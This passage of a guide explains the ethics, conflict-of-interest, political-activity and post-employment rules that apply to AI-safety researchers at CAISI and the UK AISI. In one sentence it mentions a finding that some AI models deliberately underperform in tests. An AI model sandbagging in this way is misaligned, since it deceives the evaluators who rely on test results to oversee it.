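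Section 208 of title 18 makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. The ban also covers the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside organisation they help to run or work for, and a prospective employer with whom they are negotiating. Small holdings in publicly traded companies are exempt. A scientist who kept a large stake in Anthropic could not test its models, and might also have to stay out of testing a close competitor's models. Officials usually resolve such conflicts by selling the shares or recusing themselves or, less often, by getting a written waiver from the agency.

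For one year after leaving a company or non-profit, a new official should generally stay out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. This rule applies even if the official has sold any shares in the former employer. It covers a testing agreement with that employer but not general guidance for all AI developers. The agency may allow an exception if it decides that its need for the official's expertise outweighs the concern about apparent bias. CAISI has good reason to make such exceptions, since someone who has just left Anthropic may know more than anyone else at CAISI about testing the company's models, but doing so exposes it to criticism.

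The period grows to two years if the old employer made an extraordinary payment of more than $10,000 after learning that the person was going into government. Money owed under an established scheme does not count, but a special bonus for entering public service probably would.

The one-year rule does not automatically cover foundations that funded a former employer. But under the standards, employees should use the same procedure when other circumstances would raise a question about their impartiality. A scientist whose last three salaries all depended on one foundation should raise this with the ethics office before working on a matter that involves the foundation.

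Section 209 of title 18 bars officials from accepting a salary, or a supplement to one, from a private source for their government work, and bars the source from paying it. A donor who wanted more AI experts in government could not make up the difference between a CAISI salary and one at an AI company. The law has exceptions for special government employees and some IPA assignments, and employees may usually stay in a former employer's pension plan.

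### Leaving for an AI company or an advocacy group

The restrictions start before an official leaves government. An official who is looking for a job with an AI company must stay out of matters that affect the company, even if no job results.

After that, section 207 of title 18 limits contacts with the government on someone else's behalf:

- A permanent ban covers any specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which the person took part personally and substantially. They may not try to influence federal officials or courts about it.
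- A two-year ban covers specific matters that were pending under the person's official responsibility in their last year, even if they did no work on them.
- For one year, senior officials may not contact their old agency on behalf of others to seek official action on any matter. Most CAISI scientists are not senior enough for this ban. The most senior officials have a two-year ban with a wider reach.

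An advocacy group could hire a former CAISI scientist the day after she leaves. The post-employment bans do not cover lobbying state legislatures or, for most career staff, Congress. The scientist could write reports, draft bills, give interviews and advise colleagues who contact CAISI. She could usually contact CAISI herself about general AI policy, because a policy for the whole industry is not a matter between specific parties. But if she had tested a model under an agreement with OpenAI, she could never go back to CAISI on the group's behalf to argue for a different outcome under that agreement. An exception lets former officials supply purely scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts.

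Former employees are still bound by their duties to protect classified information and by any confidentiality agreements they signed. The agency's ethics office can advise them after they leave, but anyone planning to move straight into advocacy should get its advice in writing before leaving.

### Penalties and uneven enforcement

The Merit Systems Protection Board can punish Hatch Act violations by dismissing, demoting, suspending or reprimanding employees, barring them from federal jobs for up to five years, or imposing a civil penalty of up to $1,000. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes three settlements that led to suspensions. One employee accepted 30 days without pay after sending up to ten political messages a day on at least 31 working days. Another was suspended for 21 days for promoting a presidential candidate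 to a patient during a mental health test on Election Day. A supervisor who had run for partisan office, won and asked for donations was suspended for ten days.

In August 2026 the Office of Special Counsel filed complaints against two federal employees who had run for state legislatures despite warnings. According to *OSC Files Disciplinary Action Complaints Against Two Federal Employees* (2026), one of them told the Department of Veterans Affairs, where he or she worked, that he or she was resigning to run, then withdrew the resignation after losing the primary. The employee also used the government's licensed copy of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to make campaign flyers.

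In May 2024, Hampton Dellinger, then head of the Office of Special Counsel, announced three changes to its Hatch Act enforcement (*Special Counsel Dellinger Announces Updates to OSC's Hatch Act Enforcement*). The Office would take cases against White House officers to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a policy that was short-lived. It would also bring cases against people who had left government, and ban candidates' campaign items from federal workplaces all year.

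The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions* (2025) undid all three changes in April 2025, although it only paused cases against former employees. The Office argued that disciplining commissioned White House officers through the Board would conflict with the president's power of appointment, and that the year-round ban restricted free speech and confused people. Our scientist may now put a defeated candidate's mug on her desk after the election, but not a party's mug. After a judge at the Board ruled that it could hear cases against former employees, the Office's *OSC Issues New Hatch Act Advisory Opinion* announced in December 2025 that these cases would resume, so resigning no longer ends a case.

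Critics say that the Office pursues junior staff and spares powerful officials. In August 2026, CREW's *Outstanding Complaints regarding Hatch Act Violations by Senior Political Appointees* (2026) listed six senior Trump appointees whose cases were still open. CREW, a watchdog group, had waited more than a year for a decision on Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. The Office took only seven months to report on Martin O'Malley, a Biden appointee who criticised Trump in an interview. The Office replied in Government Executive's *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials* (2026) that it doesn't comment on open cases. CREW concedes that tight budgets and changes of leadership have made enforcement harder but points out that its complaints concern public interviews and posts, which are easy to check.

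Some of the inequality comes from the law. The Board has no power over Senate-confirmed officials such as Lutnick, so only the president can discipline them. Unlike their staff, they may also campaign on duty, so long as they don't use their authority to sway the vote. Greene (2026), in *Trump Officials Are Hitting the Campaign Trail. Are They Allowed To?*, reports that Lutnick joined Trump at a rally for an Alaska senator in October. Attending the rally was not in itself a breach of the Act. But the law does not explain the slow investigations. The Office's argument about the president's powers concerns who may punish White House officers, not how long it takes to decide whether they broke the rules, so CREW's argument is stronger on the public record.

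CREW's president, Donald Sherman, told Federal News Network's *What the Hatch Act's return to the status quo means for feds* that the 2025 reversal would also make it easier to target civil servants. This is less convincing, since the new rule on campaign items gives career staff more freedom. They are still the people the Office can take to the Board, though. It often warns them first, and both employees in the August cases had continued after being warned. But the supervisor who won his election lost ten days' pay even though he resigned the seat as soon as he learned that he had broken the law.

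## Joining, serving in and leaving the UK civil service

A researcher who joins AISI usually becomes a civil servant. The 2010 Act that provides for the Civil Service Code normally requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, can make exceptions.

AISI asked for an exception to the usual competition in 2024, because the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting pilot of "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of specialists without that competition if the role and the hiring process met set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors the appointments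 and publishes the most senior ones. It later allowed AISI to make more of them and offered the arrangement to other organisations. AISI still recruits openly for some posts, including one of its two leadership posts, which it advertised in June 2026 (AI Security Institute, *Director AISI*).

A record of public writing can help an applicant. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, another 2026 advertisement, asks for a record of good work, which may consist of "technical publications, blog posts, or other publicly visible contributions". AISI's advertisements also refer applicants to the Civil Service Code. In the *Expression of Interest* for its cyber team, AISI says that it may use AI tools to summarise and rank applications but will not use them to look for information about applicants online. It does not say that hiring staff won't look, so applicants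 should assume that someone may read their old posts. An applicant who has called the government's AI policy reckless should be ready to explain how they would help carry it out.

Small political donations matter less in the UK than in the United States. British parties have to name donors only for gifts well above £1,000, so a £20 gift leaves no public record.

### Declaring outside interests

The Civil Service Management Code (UK government, 2016) requires staff to declare any shares or business interests that they could benefit through their official position, including those they know their spouse, partner or children hold. The department can then tell them to sell the holdings. Staff must also declare conflicts that arise from membership of societies and other organisations, and ask permission before taking outside work that might affect their job. A new AISI researcher should therefore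 declare an unpaid seat on the board of an AI safety charity, but does not need to declare an opinion, such as the belief that AI could kill everyone.

Ministers appointed Ian Hogarth directly as AISI's chair, and he declared his interests under the separate code for board members. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four investments that fell within the scope of his work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three, along with a stake in Faculty that he did not have to sell. The sales used prices from June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from later events. He arranged to make no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

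Hogarth also agreed not to pass on non-public information and to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had an interest. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but took no part in its decisions on companies within AISI's scope. These arrangements let a working technology investor chair a body that tests AI companies, at some cost to himself, as Anthropic's value has multiplied since 2023.

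### What impartiality requires

*The Civil Service code* (UK government, 2015) defines integrity as putting public service above personal interests, honesty as being truthful and open, and objectivity as basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence. An AISI researcher must therefore tell ministers about a test result that undermines their policy. Once ministers have decided, the researcher may not obstruct the decision, for instance by delaying an evaluation the ministers need.

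Impartiality means acting on the merits of the case and serving governments of different parties equally well. A blog post accusing the technology secretary of doing whatever AI companies want would make current ministers lose confidence in its author. A post calling the opposition's AI plans dangerous could make it hard for its author to work for the next government.

The Management Code defines political activity more widely than the Hatch Act does, to include speaking in public or publishing views on "matters of national political controversy" even when no party is involved. Most civil servants must also avoid commenting on controversies that affect their own ministers' responsibilities. The ministers in charge of AISI's department are largely responsible for AI policy, so AISI researchers have the least freedom to comment on the subject they know best. A CAISI scientist may praise a state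 AI bill on a personal blog in the evening, but an AISI researcher who did the same for a controversial bill in Parliament could be disciplined.

The British rule has a reasonable purpose. Ministers are unlikely to show early plans to officials who might attack them online, and AISI's influence depends on seeing those plans. But the rule also means the public seldom hears what people who have tested unreleased models think the law should be.

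### Political activity by grade

The Management Code divides civil servants into three groups.

| Group | Who is in it | National politics | Local politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically free | Industrial and non-office grades | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intermediate | Everyone in neither of the other groups | With permission | With permission |
| Politically restricted | The Senior Civil Service, the levels just below it and trainees on the Fast Stream graduate scheme | Forbidden | With permission |

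National political activity includes canvassing for a party or parliamentary candidate, holding party office and commenting publicly on national controversies. Local political activity includes the same things at council level, as well as standing for a council. Neither list includes joining a party or giving it money, so an ordinary donation should not need permission. No group may take part in politics on duty or on official premises, and a civil servant who wants to stand for Parliament must resign.

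AISI hires researchers at Levels 3 to 7, but its advertisements do not say which civil service grades these match. Base pay is at most £48,540 at Levels 3 and 4, which probably puts those researchers in the intermediate group. It rises to £63,165 at Level 5 and £76,475 at Levels 6 and 7, which suggests Grades 7 and 6, the two just below the Senior Civil Service. Researchers at Levels 5 to 7 are therefore probably politically restricted, and AISI's director certainly is. When AISI advertised research posts on its model transparency team in 2026, it expected to fill them at Level 4, or Level 5 for exceptional candidates. A single promotion could end a Level 4 researcher's freedom to canvass in a general election. DSIT's personnel team can confirm which group a post is in.

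Departments should normally give permission unless the post is "sensitive". These include posts that involve advising ministers closely, regularly speaking for the government to companies or pressure groups, or working in areas subject to national security. Much of AISI's work fits at least one of these descriptions, so even a Level 3 researcher may be refused. The department must explain a refusal, and the researcher can appeal. A department may also withdraw permission at any time if circumstances change.

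Secondees should check whether their agreement includes these political rules as well as the Civil Service Code. A secondee from a campaigning charity should also ask the charity to keep their name out of its campaigns during the secondment.

Officials have to take more care before elections. The UK government's *May 2026 Elections* (2026) set periods of special care beginning on 26 March for the Scottish Parliament, 8 April for the Welsh Senedd and 16 April for English local elections. It classed the Scottish and Welsh elections as national politics and the council and mayoral elections as local. A restricted AISI researcher could therefore have asked permission to canvass for a London council candidate but not for a Senedd candidate. The guidance also applied to social media and advised departments to consider postponing announcements that could affect the campaigns, so a report on AI-generated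 election propaganda might have had to wait until after the elections.

### One researcher's five plans

Suppose that a Level 4 researcher at AISI, in the intermediate group, has five plans while Parliament is debating a contested government AI bill.

| Plan | Approval needed | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a technical paper on AISI's tests | AISI or DSIT, in advance | Usually yes |
| Post on a forum under his own name that the bill is too weak | DSIT | No |
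| Sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development | DSIT | Probably no |
| Speak at a conference with journalists present | DSIT, and possibly a minister | Probably yes, on technical work |
| Canvass for a party | DSIT | Depends on how sensitive his post is |

The Management Code requires staff to get clearance before publishing anything that draws on official information or experience. Clearance should be routine for the paper, since AISI offers its staff opportunities to publish, but it is more doubtful if he argues on the last page that the law should require the tests. A paper based entirely on work he did before joining may not need clearance, but he should ask before listing AISI as his affiliation.

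The forum post is the clearest breach. The UK government's *Social media guidance for civil servants* (2014) applies the same standards to personal posts as to official ones, and warns that inappropriate posts can lead to dismissal. Staff should not comment on government policy without authorisation. Adding "these are my own views" would not help, because ministers could lose confidence in him even if every reader knew he was speaking for himself. A pseudonym would make him harder to identify, but the post would still be a breach. He could probably write about a published finding that some models deliberately underperform in tests if he did not mention the bill. But if he posted it on the morning of the vote, his managers might reasonably see it as lobbying.

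Neither code mentions open letters, but if ministers want AI development to continue, signing a call for a pause publicly opposes their policy, even if he leaves out his job title. A letter saying only that governments should take AI risks seriously is less clear-cut, since ministers may well agree with it, but he should still ask first. A letter he signed before joining does not breach the rules, though he should stop promoting it.

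The Civil Service Code requires ministerial authorisation for any contact with the media, including at the conference, though a minister may have delegated that authority for certain posts. He should tell DSIT that journalists will be there, get his slides cleared and agree on how to handle questions about the bill. If a reporter approaches him over coffee, he should refer them to the press office.

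DSIT could also allow some kinds of canvassing and not others. The Welsh Government (2022), for example, tells its staff that it may permit anonymous telephone canvassing but not door-to-door canvassing. A researcher who represents AISI in meetings with AI companies would probably get a stricter answer from DSIT than one who maintains AISI's software.

AISI staff write publicly under their own names. Joseph Bloom, who leads its model transparency team, recruited for the team on the LessWrong forum. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, he replied to a question while "only representing my personal views", and said that finding flaws in companies' safety arguments could create pressure for better ones. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that "a dose of groupthink" helped narrow the range of safety work inside AI companies. Both posts discuss AI companies and AISI's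 work candidly, and neither attacks a UK government policy. They are consistent with a working rule that staff may discuss research, jobs and AI risk but not criticise ministers. But two posts by senior staff are weak evidence, and junior researchers may not have the same latitude.

### The dispute over public speaking

The rules on officials speaking at events became a public argument in 2025, after the government sent departments unpublished guidance on who should speak for it. White and Thomas, of the think tank the Institute for Government, wrote in *The government should not ban public servants from speaking in public* that the prime minister's communications team had banned all officials from events with audience questions or where the media were likely to be present. They argued that ministers could not attend every specialist discussion and that officials often knew the details better.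 They acknowledged the institute's own interest in having officials speak at such events.

Ministers described the guidance as much narrower. A Cabinet Office minister told the House of Lords in July 2025 that it covered only "anything that pertains to the media" (Westminster Brief, *NHS, Armed Forces and Civil Service Staff*). When asked to publish it, another minister pointed to the Management Code's rule on clearing material in advance (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Servants*, 2025). That rule would justify checking a speech but does not explain a ban on answering questions. Civil Service World's *Former top civil servants sign letter urging ministers to withdraw guidance* quotes the signatories' complaint that the guidance was causing "confusion and a chilling effect on public discussion".

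The government partly relaxed its restrictions on officials speaking in public. In a letter of 14 October 2025, reproduced in the Institute for Government's *An exchange of letters between the IfG and the government*, the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said that officials could take part in events with people from their sector, though departments might require further approval if the media were likely to attend. Markson (2025), in *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*, adds that the head of the civil service had already confirmed that scientific and medical experts could continue their public and media work. AISI researchers have a good case for counting as scientific experts, but it would be wise to get that confirmed in writing.

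Thomas-Symonds told Parliament on 18 March 2026 that the government was still developing updated guidance and would finish it "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2026). He gave no date and did not commit to publishing it. Until the government publishes guidance, a researcher must rely on DSIT's interpretation of a document that outsiders cannot check.

The 2015 Civil Service Code applies for now, but it too may change. Antonia Romeo, who became head of the civil service in 2026, has promised to refresh it, but a ministerial answer in June, recorded by Parallel Parliament, gave no timetable. The refresh was still awaited on 9 November, when *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* (Hill, 2026) urged her to rewrite the Code around new values such as excellence and courage. The next day, in her lecture *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*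 (Romeo, 2026), she said it was essential to preserve its existing values. A new text is therefore unlikely to let civil servants campaign against government policy.

### Raising concerns from inside

Under the Code, a researcher who thinks the government is getting AI badly wrong may argue this internally as forcefully as the evidence allows. Disagreement with a policy is not grounds for a complaint under the Code, but an instruction to leave an inconvenient test result out of advice to ministers would be, because it conflicts with the Code's requirement of objectivity.

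The researcher should normally raise a concern first with a line manager or one of the department's nominated officers, who advise staff on the Code. If the response is unsatisfactory, the researcher can go to the Civil Service Commission, which also considers complaints brought to it directly. The department must ensure that nobody suffers for raising a concern. The researcher should report evidence of a crime to the police or another appropriate authority.

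If none of this resolves the matter and the researcher still cannot carry out the instruction, the Code says they must resign. They still may not publish confidential test results after resigning, because the duty of confidentiality and the criminal law on official secrets continue to apply. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects some whistleblowers, but anyone thinking of going outside the official channels should see a lawyer first.

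### Leaving for a company or a campaign

The Business Appointment Rules are meant to stop officials from favouring a future employer, or from selling their contacts and inside knowledge after they leave. They normally apply for two years after officials leave the Senior Civil Service and for one year after they leave more junior posts.

Most former officials need approval for a new job only in certain cases, such as when they have dealt officially with the new employer in the last two years, have seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information, or plan to lobby the government on its behalf. A researcher who had tested Anthropic's models would have to apply before joining Anthropic, and probably before joining OpenAI. Someone leaving to lobby ministers for an AI safety charity would also have to apply. A theorist who had never dealt with a university might not need approval to work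 there.

If the researcher needs approval, they should not accept or announce the job before getting it. The department can impose a waiting period, a ban on lobbying or limits on the work, and may sometimes pay the person while they wait. It decides most cases itself. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has advised on cases involving the most senior officials, replacing the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments in that role.

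Michael Potter's case shows how this works at the top. He had been the Government Chief Digital Officer, with a role that included DSIT, and left on 5 November 2024. He later sought a paid, part-time place on the advisory board of UKAI, a trade association for AI companies. In the Civil Service Commission's *Paid appointment with UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026), the Commission agreed, on five conditions. Potter could never use privileged information from his time in office. Until 5 November 2026, he also could not:

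- lobby the UK government for UKAI or use his contacts to help it
- advise UKAI on government bids or contracts
- initiate contact with the government on UKAI's behalf
- advise on policies or operations that he had materially helped to develop, or on work for partners or clients with whom he had had a material relationship in office

The Commission saw little risk that the job was a reward, because Potter had not met UKAI or made decisions about it in office. More than 14 months had also passed since he left, so his inside knowledge was getting old. UKAI advises the government on AI policy, so the Commission was more concerned about his contacts and added the ban on initiating contact.

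A former director of AISI who joined an advocacy group could expect similar conditions. Potter's conditions would not stop that person from writing a newspaper article calling for stricter AI laws, provided it revealed nothing confidential and was not a way of helping with forbidden work. An ordinary researcher would usually face a shorter period and might need no approval, but should ask DSIT's personnel team before accepting the new job.
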